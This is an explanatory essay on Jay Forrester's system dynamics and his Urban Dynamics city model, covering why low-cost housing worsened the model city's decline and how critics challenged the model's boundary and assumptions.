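# Forrester's Urban Dynamics and the Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems

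## What did Forrester claim about social systems?

Jay Wright Forrester (1918–2016) was an American electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He founded system dynamics, a method of simulating companies, cities and other social systems on a computer. Outside engineering he is known mostly for claiming that human intuition is badly suited to social systems, so well-meant laws and programmes often achieve nothing and sometimes worsen the problems they are meant to solve. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) based much of the case on a model of a city he published in 1969, in which building low-cost housing made urban decline worse. The paper grew out of his testimony on 7 October 1970 to the Subcommittee on Urban Growth of the US House Committee on Banking and Currency.

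### From radar antennas to cities

Forrester grew up on a Nebraska cattle ranch and came to MIT in 1939, where he worked on servomechanisms, feedback controls that measure how far a device is from its intended position and move it there. During the Second World War he built one that held a radar antenna steady while its ship pitched and rolled. *Jay W. Forrester* (Lane and Sterman, 2019), a memorial tribute by two researchers in the field he founded, describes how he stayed aboard the aircraft carrier *Lexington* in combat to keep the device running. After the war he led the team that built Whirlwind, for years the only computer fast enough to simulate an aircraft in real time, and he invented the magnetic core memory that became the industry's standard.

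In 1956 Forrester moved to MIT's new school of management. His first problem came from General Electric, whose appliance plants in Kentucky went through a three-year cycle of hiring and layoffs, according to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*. The plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and then, a few years later, laid off half their staff. The usual explanation was the business cycle. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, a 1989 talk, Forrester recalled asking how the company decided on hiring and inventory. He set up notebook columns for inventories, employees and orders, and worked out week by week how many people the company's rules would lead it to hire. Employment could swing even when incoming orders stayed constant, so the rules alone were enough to produce instability.

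*Jay Wright Forrester* (Lane and Sterman, 2011) contrasts the antenna's servomechanism, which damped the motion of the ship, with General Electric's managers, who together amplified small disturbances into large ones even though each was sensibly correcting their own inventory. Forrester set out the method in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). He turned to cities in 1968, when John F. Collins, a former mayor of Boston, moved into the office next to his.

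### Stocks, flows and loops in a shop

System dynamics uses two kinds of quantity. A stock is something that accumulates, such as houses or money in a bank account, and a flow is the rate at which a stock rises or falls. Forrester (2009), in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, compared them to a company's accounts, in which the balance sheet lists stocks, the profit and loss statement lists flows, and no other page is of comparable importance.

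A shop can illustrate the remaining concepts. The crates on its shelf are a stock, deliveries are the inflow and sales are the outflow. Suppose the owner wants 100 crates on the shelf and sells 10 a week. Each week the owner orders 10 crates plus the number needed to bring the shelf back to 100, or fewer than 10 if the shelf holds more than 100. This rule creates a balancing loop, a chain of cause and effect that counteracts a change. A shortfall leads to larger orders, and the deliveries remove the shortfall. Now suppose there is a delay of three weeks between order and delivery. In week 1 a customer buys 20 extra crates, and from then on sales stay at 10 a week.

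| Week | Delivered | Sold | On the shelf | Ordered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 120 | 0 |
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 140 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 140 | 0 |

The owner orders the missing 20 crates three times, because the shelf still looks short in weeks 2 and 3. The owner then stops ordering. When the stock falls back to 100 crates in week 11, nothing is on its way, so it drops to 80 and the cycle repeats. The stock swings between 80 and 140 about every eleven weeks, indefinitely, even though customers buy a steady 10. An owner who counted the crates already on order would have ordered 30 once, and the stock would have returned to 100 in week 4 and stayed there. Donella Meadows, who worked on the successor to Forrester's world model, discusses a similar shop in *Thinking in Systems*,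 where an owner who ignores what will sell while an order is in transit never gets the inventory quite high enough.

A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. If customers see gaps on a shelf and buy extra to be safe, the shelf empties faster, which gives them more reason to buy extra. Lane and Sterman describe the same loop between firms, where customers respond to slow delivery by ordering further ahead, which slows delivery further.

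The shop is also nonlinear. In a linear system, every net flow is a weighted sum of the stocks plus a constant. Richardson writes this as dX<sub>k</sub>/dt = a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>X<sub>1</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>X<sub>n</sub> in *What Jay Didn't Tell Us*, an affectionate review of Forrester's working habits. The shop doesn't fit this equation because sales follow demand only until the shelf is empty, and then stop no matter how much customers want to buy. Richardson points out that nonlinearity lets control pass from one loop to another. The owner's ordering governs what happens when the shelf is full, but the customers' hoarding may take over when it is nearly empty, and a remedy that worked last month may stop working.

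The "order" of a system is the number of its stocks. The shop has at least two (crates on the shelf and crates in transit), which is the minimum for oscillation. A high-order system has many interacting stocks. Forrester thought intuition already fails at five, the number in the world model he built in 1970 for the Club of Rome, a private group concerned with global problems. Its stocks are population, capital, natural resources, pollution and the share of capital devoted to agriculture. Most of the runs he published ended in decline or collapse. A larger successor to the model became the basis of *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

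### The argument from mental models

Forrester argued that people who make decisions about a city already rely on a model of it, since nobody has an actual city in their head. A legislator voting on a housing bill uses a few remembered concepts and relationships, which shift in the course of a conversation and which colleagues may not share. Many people would object that social science knows too little to write down a useful model of a city, but they should then also think we know too little to pass the bill. Forrester's argument seems right, but it shows only that models are unavoidable, not that written ones are better.

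Forrester's case for written models starts from his finding that managers in troubled companies perceived their immediate surroundings correctly. They knew what they were trying to achieve and which crises would force them to act, and they could give rational reasons for what they did. When he combined their stated policies in a simulation, the policies were in many cases enough to cause the trouble the managers were fighting. Sometimes the presumed remedy made things worse, which led the managers to apply more of it. He thought governments fall into the same spiral, because the way a programme does harm is hard to see, while the worsening problem is obvious and prompts greater effort.

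Forrester argued that people describe the parts of a system fairly well but infer the behaviour of the whole badly. His main evidence came from a procedure in which a modeller writes down one person's assumptions and revises the model until that person agrees with every one of them. When the computer runs the model, the system usually does not behave as the person expected. Forrester attributed this to evolution, since until recently nobody needed to understand systems with many feedback loops, and to experience with simple systems, which teaches people to look for causes close to symptoms. His 1995 revision of the paper gives the example of a hot stove, which burns at once and at the place of contact. A computer, by contrast, traces the consequences of stated assumptions "without doubt or error". On this account, people should describe the parts and the computer should work out what follows.

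The procedure can show that a person's assumptions contradict their expectations, but not which of the two is wrong. Forrester held that the assumptions are usually more reliable. Yet an official's expectation may be based on knowledge that never came up in the interview, in which case the surprise is a sign that the model lacks something. Forrester partly acknowledged this in his 2009 introduction, where he wrote that a model's first runs may be absurd and send the modeller back to repair it, and that only later do surprises begin to teach something about real life. The modeller must still judge when that point has come, although the method was supposed to reduce the reliance on judgement.

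### Three behaviours that mislead

The 1971 paper lists three characteristics of social systems that mislead people. The 1995 revision adds the phrase "especially dangerous" to describe these characteristics.

Forrester claimed that social systems are insensitive to most of the policy changes people choose. People look for a cause near the symptom and find a plausible one, but it is usually another symptom of the same feedback loops. His example was bad housing in poor districts. When the city builds more housing, the population rises and fills the added homes.

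Forrester also claimed that social systems have a few sensitive points, where a small change has a large effect. These points are not where most people expect them, and someone who finds one will probably change it in the wrong direction. His example was again housing, which he thought a city should reduce to help its poorer residents. Richardson reports that Forrester recalled spending perhaps two weeks on versions of slum replacement, all of which failed in the long run, before he tried demolition without replacement.

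Finally, Forrester claimed that a policy's short-run and long-run effects conflict. A policy that improves the system within five to ten years usually makes it worse after ten, and a policy with lasting benefits may make it worse at first. (The 1995 text repeats the claim without the numbers.) Voters and officials see the early effects, so in his view they tend to choose the wrong policies.

Housing appears under both of the first two headings, first as an area where intervention has little effect and then as one where it has a large harmful effect. These claims can be consistent if they refer to different outcomes. New housing might leave crowding about the same while reducing the number of jobs. But the difference between a policy that the system neutralises and one that does harm matters a great deal to a legislator, and Forrester's summary of the city results, that common programmes lay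 "between neutral and detrimental", does not separate the two.

### Offset, null effect and backfire

A policy's net effect on its goal is the difference between the outcome with the policy and the outcome without it. This equals D − R, where D is the policy's direct effect and R is the amount that the system's responses take away. If R is between zero and D, the result is an offset, meaning that the policy achieves less than D, or nothing if R equals D. If R is greater than D, the result is a backfire, meaning that the policy leaves its goal worse off than doing nothing would have. A null effect is a finding of no detectable difference from doing nothing. It may reflect a complete offset, but it can also occur because the policy had no direct effect or because the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

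A policy backfires only if it makes the problem it targets worse than doing nothing would have. If unemployment rises from 8 to 9 per cent after a programme starts, but would have risen to 10 without it, the programme worked. Harm to some other goal is not backfire either, though it may be a good reason to reject the policy. One of the traps Forrester described, in which suppressing one symptom causes trouble elsewhere, often involves harm to another goal rather than backfire.

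Forrester's job-training example shows how responses to a policy can first cancel most of its benefit and then make it harmful. He added to the city model a programme that cost nothing and moved unskilled people straight into skilled work. About half of the gain disappeared because businesses cut back their own training. Nearly all the rest was lost because the extra skilled workers raised unemployment among the skilled, and some dropped back into the unskilled group. The programme then pushed unemployment up because its publicity attracted unemployed people from other cities. Without an assumption of that kind, the model would have shown the programme doing little good but no harm.

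Forrester's thesis therefore contains four claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

Forrester's psychological claim was that people misjudge how systems with feedback and delay behave, even when they know the parts. Experimenters can test this in a laboratory without involving any real policy. Forrester based the claim on his experience with clients and gave no count of how often they misjudged a system.

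Forrester also claimed that social systems often offset the effects of policies. This could be true even if everyone understood feedback perfectly. Officials might foresee that half of a policy's benefit will be lost and still think the other half is worth paying for.

The claim that policies often backfire is much stronger, and Forrester worded it more strongly over time. In 1971 he wrote that programmes caused the reverse of the desired result "at times"; by 1995 he wrote "often". People who merely misunderstood a system would push a sensitive point the right way about half the time, so Forrester needs a reason why they would systematically push it the wrong way. He suggests that the apparent cause lies close to the symptom, but this explains why people intervene in the wrong place better than why they would push in the wrong direction. Supporting "often" would also take a count of real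 programmes, which he did not have. He drew on his work with companies, the city model and a preliminary world model. Richardson, who admires the boldness, traces the three behaviours to a list of six in *Urban Dynamics* and acknowledges that Forrester's generalisations went beyond his data.

The last claim is that computer models do better than intuition. This is hard to dispute if it means only that a computer works out the consequences of given assumptions more reliably than a person does, but policy also needs the assumptions to be right. Forrester granted that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it, and that its hypotheses may at first be no better than those of intuition. He expected them to improve quickly once they were explicit and open to criticism. In 1971 he wrote that the city model's results confirmed and explained much of what had been happening in American cities,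 but he did not compare its forecasts with those of experienced officials to see which were more accurate.

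## How did the model city decline, and why did housing make it worse?

Forrester had never studied cities before February 1968, when Collins became a professor of urban affairs at MIT and the two began working together. Ghaffarzadegan, Lyneis and Richardson note in *How Small System Dynamics Models Can Help the Public Policy Process* that Collins had direct experience of many urban problems, including joblessness, poor schools and congestion. In *Social Systems Analysis*, a report for the Science Council of Canada, Forrester (1970) described how their conversations led to a model. He first chose the behaviour he wanted to explain, a city's growth followed by stagnation. He spent several weeks talking to people who knew cities intimately, looked for relationships that might produce this behaviour, and wrote equations for them. He did not estimate the equations from statistics, and they do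 not describe any particular city.

### Three ages of business, three classes of housing

The model has nine stocks, all on a fixed area of land. The lifespans in the table come from *An Answer from the Computer* (1971), a long account of the model in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson.

| Sector | First class | Second class | Third class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business | New enterprise (12 years) | Mature business (20 years) | Declining industry (30 years) |
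| Housing | Premium housing (30 years) | Worker housing (50 years) | Underemployed housing (50 years) |
| People | Managers and professionals | Labour (skilled and semi-skilled) | Underemployed |

With a lifespan of 30 years, about a thirtieth of the stock moves to the next class each year. Premium housing turns into worker housing, and worker housing turns into housing for the underemployed, which people eventually abandon or demolish. In the basic version of the model, nobody builds homes for the underemployed. They live in crowded homes that better-off people have left. In *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, a master's essay that reran the full model, Jarzynka (2006) points out that Forrester put four times as many people in a home of the lowest class as in a premium one. A house therefore has room for more people as it ages.

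Businesses, by contrast, offer fewer and worse jobs as they age. The Harvard Crimson adds that managers make up a smaller share of a firm's workforce as it ages, and that businesses become obsolete faster in a boom than in a slump. An ageing city can therefore house more people but has fewer jobs for them.

People can move up a class if there are jobs for them. When new firms need managers, some skilled workers become managers, which leaves openings for the underemployed. Builders respond to demand from each class but slow down as the land fills.

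The model has 118 basic equations. Beumer, van Gameren and colleagues (1978) analysed their structure and found that only 42 of the 118 variables determine the model's behaviour over time. They also found that the city's growth depends essentially on attractiveness and mobility, which govern changes in labour and unemployment and, through them, changes in housing and business.

### What draws people to the city

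Attractiveness enters the model through the equation for the number of underemployed people who arrive each year:

Arrivals = n × (U + L) × A<sub>p</sub>

U and L are the numbers of underemployed people and of labour already in the city, and n is a normal rate of arrival. A<sub>p</sub> is the city's attractiveness as people elsewhere perceive it. Actual attractiveness, A, is a product of five multipliers:

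A = M × H × E × J × P

Bartelet's *Analysis of the boundaries and a possible extension* defines the five multipliers that determine the city's attractiveness. M is how readily the underemployed move up into skilled work, H is the availability of housing for them, E is public spending per head, J is the availability of jobs, and P is the existence of a programme that builds low-cost housing. Each multiplier is 1 under the conditions Forrester took as normal. If all five were 10 per cent above normal, attractiveness would be 61 per cent above normal, since 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61. If any one were zero, nobody would come, whatever the values of the other four.

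News of a change travels slowly. Perceived attractiveness closes a fraction of the gap between itself and actual attractiveness each year:

dA<sub>p</sub>/dt = (A − A<sub>p</sub>) / T

Suppose T is 20 years, the normal arrival rate is 5 per cent a year, and U and L add up to 100,000. At an attractiveness of 1, 5,000 people arrive each year. If a new programme raises attractiveness to 1.5 and keeps it there, arrivals rise to about 5,100 a year after one year and about 6,600 a year after twenty, even without counting the city's growth. The programme's benefits are visible at once, but most of the migration it causes comes long after the officials who started it have left. This is one source of the conflict between short-run and long-run effects that Forrester thought typical of social systems.

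Forrester concluded from the equation that, in equilibrium, all areas must be equally attractive to any given class of people. If an area is more attractive than its surroundings, people move in, crowding the housing, taking the jobs and overloading the schools until the advantage is gone. He suggested that doubters imagine a city with high wages, plentiful good housing, excellent schools, clean air and low prices, and ask how long it would stay that way.

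A simplified city shows what this implies for housing. Suppose attractiveness is homes per household multiplied by jobs per household, and equals 1 everywhere else. The city starts with 100 homes, 100 households and 100 jobs. If it raises housing to 1.25 homes per household and maintains that ratio, attractiveness rises to 1.25. Households then move in until there are only 0.8 jobs per household, which returns attractiveness to 1 (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

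| Case, after migration has stopped | Homes | Jobs | Households | Homes per household | Jobs per household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No programme | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City builds until it has 1.25 homes per household | 156 | 100 | 125 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| City builds 25 homes once | 125 | 100 | 112 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| City builds 25 homes on land that supported 10 jobs | 125 | 90 | 106 | 1.18 | 0.85 |

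Keeping housing at 1.25 takes 56 extra homes, since newcomers occupy many of them. If the city builds 25 homes once and stops, migration removes about half of the housing improvement and leaves jobs scarcer. The last row adds competition for land, which matters a lot in Forrester's model. Fewer people move in than in the row above, but jobs are still harder to find.

In every row the two numbers on the right multiply to 1 (apart from rounding), so by this measure the residents are as well off as before. The attractiveness principle alone predicts that overall conditions will stay the same, not that they will get worse. Residents who care more about work than space lose, while those with the opposite priorities gain. A rise in the multiplier P can make conditions worse overall. If people come because a programme exists, and not because of anything it gives them, a P of 1.25 lowers the product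 of the other four multipliers to 0.8.

The principle also limits what any single city can do. Forrester accepted that a programme to improve a city could succeed if it eventually raised the average quality of life nationwide, because people would then have no reason to move.

### Two hundred and fifty years

In Forrester's basic run, the city starts on nearly empty land. Housing, industry and the workforce all grow exponentially for about a hundred years, because homes and jobs attract people, who create demand for more building. Once the land is full, construction drops sharply, because builders must demolish something first and most existing buildings are too new for that to be profitable. *Simulating the role of land constraints in Forrester's Urban dynamics model* (2001), a Washington State University thesis, treats the shrinking supply of unoccupied land as the decisive element in the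 decline.

While a city grows, a constant supply of new buildings keeps the share of old ones low. When growth halts, that share rises, even if no building ages any faster. Suppose business construction has been growing by 5 per cent a year for a long time. With lifespans of 12, 20 and 30 years, new enterprises then make up about 43 per cent of businesses and declining industry about 21 per cent. If construction then stays level, the share of new enterprises gradually falls to 19 per cent and that of declining industry rises to 48 per cent.

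As new enterprises mature, demand for managers falls, fewer skilled workers can move up, and fewer openings appear for the underemployed. If nothing else happened, the city would become about equally unattractive to all three classes, according to The Harvard Crimson. But old housing keeps moving down to the underemployed, so cheap homes become plentiful while jobs become scarce. Underemployed people outside the city notice the homes and keep moving in until the housing advantage is gone or other conditions are bad enough to keep people away.

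Eventually much of the oldest housing is so dilapidated that replacing it with new enterprises becomes profitable. The city revives for a while. Builders put up homes for the new managers and workers, and these homes also age and pass down to the underemployed. The cycle repeats several times, more weakly each time, until the city settles into an equilibrium with little new enterprise and a large underemployed population.

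In the final state, there are too few jobs for the underemployed but more than enough homes. Forrester thought this matched the depressed districts of American cities, where extremely crowded homes stood near abandoned buildings. Poor families shared homes to save on rent, and the area's income was too low to maintain the rest. He concluded that such districts had too much low-income housing, although most people presumed a shortage.

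Forrester's model is so large that it is hard to see which assumptions produce the decline. Louis Alfeld and Alan Graham published a much smaller version, URBAN1, in 1976, with three stocks: business structures, housing and population. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues used an adaptation of it, in which the city also grows, stagnates and decays. In URBAN1, housing lasts longer than business structures and is easier to build once the city is full. Without these two differences, unemployment still rises but the city does not decay.

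Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues compare the model's rise and fall with the populations of Philadelphia, Chicago and New York over two centuries, and think it could easily match any of them. The similarity is fairly weak evidence for the model's mechanism, because a car-owning middle class moving to the suburbs would produce a similar curve, and New York had more inhabitants in 2000 than in 1970.

### Jobs, training and federal money

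To test a policy, Forrester let the city stagnate until year 250, introduced the programme and ran the model for another 50 years. He generally made the programmes cheaper and more effective than real ones could be, so that a poor result would not be due to waste or bad administration.

One programme gave the underemployed public jobs, or transport to jobs outside the city. At first, jobs per worker increased and more people moved up into skilled work. Then more people migrated to the city, which had plenty of old housing for them. Underemployed residents needed more police and welfare spending per head, so local taxes rose and discouraged new enterprise. According to The Harvard Crimson, the city ended with the same sort of problem on a larger scale.

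Switching off part of the URBAN1 model helps show the cause. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues added jobs from outside the city's own economy, as a government programme would, and ran the model twice. In the first run, they disconnected two balancing loops. One brings people into the city when jobs are available. The other makes firms build more when workers are easy to find and less when they are scarce. People who had been looking for work took the new jobs, and unemployment fell, as the programme's designers would have expected. In the second run, with the loops reconnected, unemployment fell at first and then returned to its earlier level. New arrivals outnumbered the new jobs, and firms built slightly less than they would have without the programme. Because the researchers switched both loops together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed, though they attribute more of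 the effect to migration.

Migration returns the unemployment rate to its earlier level, but the numbers of employed and unemployed people both rise. Suppose a city has 150 workers and 100 jobs. It adds 20 jobs, and people move in until there are again 1.5 workers per job, which means 180 workers. The number without work falls from 50 to 30 and then rises to 60. A mayor would see more unemployed people than before the programme, but 20 more people would have jobs, and some of the 60 would have been unemployed wherever they lived.

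Forrester's training programme turned 5 per cent of the underemployed into skilled workers each year. The extra skilled workers crowded worker housing, and more skilled workers left the city. The programme still slightly increased upward mobility and new enterprise. Forrester concluded that even perfect training would be of questionable value to the city, but he judged housing much more harshly.

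Financial aid from the federal government did slightly more harm. Forrester assumed that the city would spend the money on things that improved the lives of the underemployed, such as schools and health care, and not on cutting local taxes. Better education helped more of them to move up, but after 50 years the city had 8 per cent more underemployed people, and 9 per cent more for each available job. These figures imply that the number of jobs for them fell by only about 1 per cent, so their chances of work worsened almost entirely because there were more of them. Local taxes also rose, despite the subsidy, because the city had more people to support.

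### Why housing did the most damage

The low-cost housing programme had the same generous terms. An outside government paid for it, so it added nothing directly to the city's taxes, and the construction work provided jobs for labour and for the underemployed. The programme aimed to build homes each year for 5 per cent of the underemployed, but it averaged only 2.5 per cent because the city ran short of land and of skilled workers, who were leaving rapidly. Even at that rate, it would build enough homes in 40 years for every underemployed person in the city, if their number stayed the same.

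Public jobs and training attracted people but also gave some of them work, whereas the main lasting effect of the housing programme was to make room for more people in a city that already had too many homes and too few jobs. The new homes also took up land that new enterprises could have used. As more underemployed people arrived, the city needed more revenue from a shrinking tax base, so it had to raise taxes, which discouraged business further. Forrester described a downward spiral in which the area's worsening poverty creates political pressure for still more low-cost housing.

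Jarzynka reran the programme and got similar results, with unemployment rising among the underemployed and fewer of them moving up into skilled work. Her comparison also tests one of Forrester's more questionable assumptions. In his model the multiplier P rises from 1, when there is no housing programme, to 3, when the programme is building at its full rate. The programme's existence alone can therefore triple the city's pull on underemployed people, in addition to the pull of the vacant homes. Jarzynka thought this effect far too strong because real housing authorities have long waiting lists and, if federal money pays for the homes, most other cities will be building them too.

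She then set P to 1 throughout, so that the programme's existence attracted nobody. The underemployed population was smaller and its employment slightly better, but the curves kept the same shapes. Halving or doubling the construction target didn't change the shapes either. Forrester's result on housing therefore doesn't depend on the assumption that the programme's existence attracts people, because the extra vacancies and the loss of land are enough to produce it.

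The effect does not depend on whom the housing is for. Forrester also tried a programme that built worker housing for 2 per cent of labour each year. In Jarzynka's rerun, this reduced crowding for both labour and the underemployed, because each new home freed an older one. But unemployment rose and upward mobility fell, much as they did under the low-cost programme. Jarzynka says she supports subsidised housing, but she found it difficult to dispute Forrester's conclusion that housing was the city's problem, at least within the model.

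The low-cost housing programme made employment worse but relieved crowding, although the underemployed in Forrester's city already had more homes than households. By the definition in the previous section, the programme backfired if its goal was to revive a poor district or help its residents into better work, but not if its goal was to house people less densely.

### Demolition and new industry

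Forrester's preferred policy reversed the housing programme. He proposed removing a small percentage of the most deteriorated housing each year while encouraging industry. Jarzynka reran the demolition part, removing 5 per cent of underemployed housing a year. With a lifespan of 50 years, this housing already loses about 2 per cent a year, so the policy raises the total loss to about 7 per cent and shortens the time a home spends in this class from 50 years to about 14.

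In her rerun of the original model, the number of underemployed people fell and the number of skilled workers rose. Unemployment among the underemployed went down, and more of them moved up each year. But the policy also increased crowding among the underemployed, and more skilled workers dropped back into that class. The extra crowding is a small problem in Forrester's city because it starts with surplus housing, but it would be a bigger one in a city where homes were already scarce.

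Forrester reported better results for the full policy of demolition and new industry. Many of the original low-income residents moved into the middle class, and private builders put up factories and better housing without a subsidy because there was now demand for them. He also reported that more low-income people moved into the revived city each year than had moved into the stagnant one. The underemployed population could still be smaller, because the size of a group depends on how long people stay in it as well as on how many join. For example, if 20 per cent more people arrive each year and each spends 30 per cent less time in the group, its size falls by 16 per cent, because 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. Forrester thought a healthy city took in poor people and quickly gave them a way out of poverty.

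The attractiveness principle still applies to such a city. If jobs are plentiful and people move up easily, something else must keep newcomers away, or they will arrive until these advantages are gone. Forrester called this a "negative counterbalance". In the stagnant city it was unemployment and a low standard of living, while in the revived city it was a housing shortage that was most severe for the underemployed.

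Forrester thought cities should choose their counterbalance deliberately. A green belt could limit a city's size, high local taxes could pay for excellent schools while deterring people who did not value them, and expensive or limited transport could keep a city compact. He compared many cities' master plans to Christmas lists because they promised more of everything to everyone and let the city's own dynamics determine the drawback. The zoning rule that Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues suggest for URBAN1 applies the same reasoning by reserving enough land for business to support the population.

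A city that chose the housing shortage would have to maintain it. Forrester wrote that the pressures that go with a chosen mode of behaviour must be "cherished and preserved", because relieving them would move the city into a different mode. A mayor who followed this advice would have to refuse to build homes for poor families who clearly lacked space, on the grounds that the shortage protected their chances of finding work.

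## Did the result come from the city, the assumptions or the goals?

Forrester's model counts people only while they live inside one city, so its results leave out the harm that a policy of keeping housing scarce does to families who want to live there but can't find a home. In the early 1970s critics reran or rebuilt the model, and many objected to this boundary. They also objected to the numbers, which Forrester had based on conversations, and to his standard for a successful policy.

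### People who leave the city

A model boundary separates what a model calculates from what it takes as given or leaves out. Forrester drew his around a fixed area of land. The environment outside can supply or absorb any number of people and never changes. The model has no suburbs, so it stops counting a manager who moves ten miles out, even one who commutes back to work.

If a policy makes poor people leave, the city's figures improve, wherever those people end up. The figures also understate the benefit of policies that help people who then move away or are replaced by newcomers. Suppose a city trains 100 underemployed people for skilled jobs, and 100 underemployed people arrive from elsewhere. The city has as many underemployed people as before, but the country has 100 fewer. If the city instead demolishes the homes of 100 underemployed people and they move to another city, the first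 city has 100 fewer, but the national total doesn't change.

In *Public Policy Conclusions from Urban Growth Models*, the physicist Leo Kadanoff and his colleague Weinblatt (1972) tested how much the model's boundary mattered. They tried three programmes: training for the unskilled, extra jobs for skilled workers, and clearance of surplus housing to free land for industry. In Forrester's original model, only clearance was effective against urban poverty. When they extended the model to all the country's central cities and the migration between them, both training and clearance reduced poverty, but extra jobs still failed. They then rebuilt the model to simulate the national economy, with suburbs as well as cities, and found that providing jobs could reduce poverty.

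The result for training is easy to understand. A single city loses part of the benefit when trained workers leave and unskilled people replace them, but these moves don't change the total in a model that includes every city. The result for jobs is harder to interpret because the national model was a complete revision of Forrester's and changed more than its boundary.

In his 1971 paper, Forrester argued that a city programme succeeds only if it raises the average quality of life nationwide. His model cannot test this, either for the programmes he rejected or for the demolition he preferred, because it holds the rest of the country constant. He could reply that his revived city took in more low-income people each year than the stagnant one and that they moved up economically faster. That would help the country if the revived city's jobs were new, but not if its firms would otherwise have opened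 elsewhere. In the model, new firms appear when conditions in the city are good, and no other city loses them.

Forrester's group at MIT worked on the suburbs missing from the model. The System Dynamics Society's catalogue of the group's memos includes papers by Alan Graham on city-suburb interactions and commuting, a one-page note by Forrester on adding a suburban ring, and a 33-page draft by Louis Alfeld called "Where are the Suburbs in Urban Dynamics?" The group also worked hard to answer Garn and Wilson (1972), who criticised the model's boundary and multipliers in *A Look at Urban Dynamics* and ran the model with alternative assumptions. After Garn presented the criticism at a conference in 1971, the group wrote a 40-page draft reply and a 23-page defence, to which Forrester added 33 pages of corrections.

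The boundary is easier to defend if the model is meant for advising a mayor. One city among hundreds has little effect on the rest of the country, so a mayor can reasonably treat the rest as fixed. But Forrester presented his results to a congressional subcommittee, and Congress can pay for housing or training in every city at once.

William Patterson, an engineer and management consultant, thought the model's boundary also explained Forrester's general claims about social systems. In *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, a review for the libertarian magazine Reason, he pointed out that every variable in the model belongs to a feedback loop. He compared this to modelling a heated room without the thermostat's setting. The modelled room returns to the same temperature whatever people do to it, so someone who studied only the model would conclude that rooms resist change. Patterson overstated the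 point, since Forrester did change some settings from outside, such as the rate of demolition, and the modelled city responded. Still, a modeller who leaves out most of the settings that people can change will find that few policies work, and that finding is not evidence that real cities resist change as much.

### Numbers from conversation

Forrester thought conversation had served him at least as well as statistics would have. In his report for the Science Council of Canada, he compared his method with econometrics, the statistical estimation of economic relationships from past data. Each coefficient in his model stood for a recognisable motive or influence, so someone familiar with that part of the city could judge whether it was plausible. An econometrician infers coefficients from the behaviour of the whole system, and they describe only the conditions under which the data were collected.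 For example, records from a growing city with plenty of land are little help in predicting what builders do when the land runs out. Forrester also believed that exact values usually mattered less than structure, meaning which quantities affect which others and the shape of the curves relating them.

This is a reasonable argument against relying on statistics alone, but it doesn't show that experienced people describe the relationships correctly, particularly for conditions they haven't seen either.

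The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried to settle the matter by paying the MIT group to validate the model. Alfeld, who directed the project, recalled in *Urban dynamics: The first fifty years* (1995) that HUD provided $210,000 for two years of work and that the project went badly. HUD insisted that the advisory committee of academics and city officials judging the results include some of the model's harshest critics. Most of the argument concerned data and validation techniques. The members, whom Alfeld describes as trained in econometrics, would not accept a relationship without published data or solid references, so they rejected almost everything. They also had no practical way to test their own ideas on the mainframe computers of the time, and they didn't trust the MIT group to interpret the model for them.

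The group asked the committee to suggest alternative hypotheses for it to test. HUD replied in 1973 that if the committee thought a hypothesis was weak but did not correct it, that was not evidence that the hypothesis should stand. Forrester answered that the critics had not spent enough time learning the method and were applying standards meant for other kinds of models.

HUD was right that the lack of a better assumption is not evidence for the one you have. Forrester held that nobody can prove any model correct and that his only had to do better than officials' mental models, but the project had no evidence that it did.

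The best chance to test the model against a real city was in Lowell, a declining Massachusetts mill town with persistent unemployment of 12 per cent. The MIT group altered a few of the model's parameters until it reproduced the town's historical growth. But the group had only the population census and a few newspaper stories to check the model's account of past housing and employment. Matching a population curve is a weak test when the modeller can adjust the parameters to fit it.

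Lowell's politicians were much more enthusiastic than the committee. Old mills and factories covered nearly all the town's land, and a main point of the model was that new employers would need some of it. Alfeld describes a factory that a defence firm had built beside a new highway and put up for sale when the government cancelled its contract. The town badly needed a high school, and for a year it held classes in the building rent-free. The owner then offered the building to the school board at a bargain price. The board refused, arguing that industry could never use it if the school stayed. Six months later Wang Industries bought it and brought 1,000 jobs to Lowell.

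The decision looks good, but it is a single case, and Wang might have found another site in the town. Alfeld acknowledges that too many outside influences affected Lowell for anyone to isolate the model's contribution, but says those who worked there know it helped. HUD concluded that the group had nothing to offer.

Even a clear success in Lowell would have been little evidence for or against Forrester's most disputed advice, because the town did not try to revive itself by demolishing the homes of the poor. It kept land for industry and enforced its building code strictly, which slowed the decay of its housing. The same group's advice to Boston in 1974 was also milder than the book's. The group saw little prospect of a large clearance programme and instead recommended more jobs for lower-income residents and the rehabilitation of old houses.

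### Changing the numbers and changing the structure

Several reruns support Forrester's belief that exact numbers matter little. *A Simplification of Forrester's Model of an Urban Area* (Stonebraker, 1972) cut the model from 20 states to 9 and from 150 equations to 81. The original 20 states include the nine main stocks and delayed perceptions, such as perceived attractiveness. The smaller model reached nearly the same equilibrium and gave comparable results for all 11 of Forrester's urban programmes.

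Forrester's housing result also held when Jarzynka removed his assumption that the mere existence of a housing programme draws extra people to the city. The research she cites on vacancy chains gave her good reason to remove it. A vacancy chain is the series of moves that begins when a household leaves its old home for a new one. The research found that the cheapest homes, at the end of the chain, usually went to people who already lived in the city. When a household from outside ended a chain, it tended to have a higher income.

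Other changes mattered more. Babcock (1972), in *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications*, reports that modifying the model to fit urban data changed its equilibrium. Gray, Pessel and Varaiya (1972), in *A Critique of Forrester's Model of an Urban Area*, studied quantities that the feedback loops do not determine, including how much labour businesses need. If businesses need fewer workers each decade, more people will be unemployed even if the city builds no housing, but Forrester's model includes no such trend.

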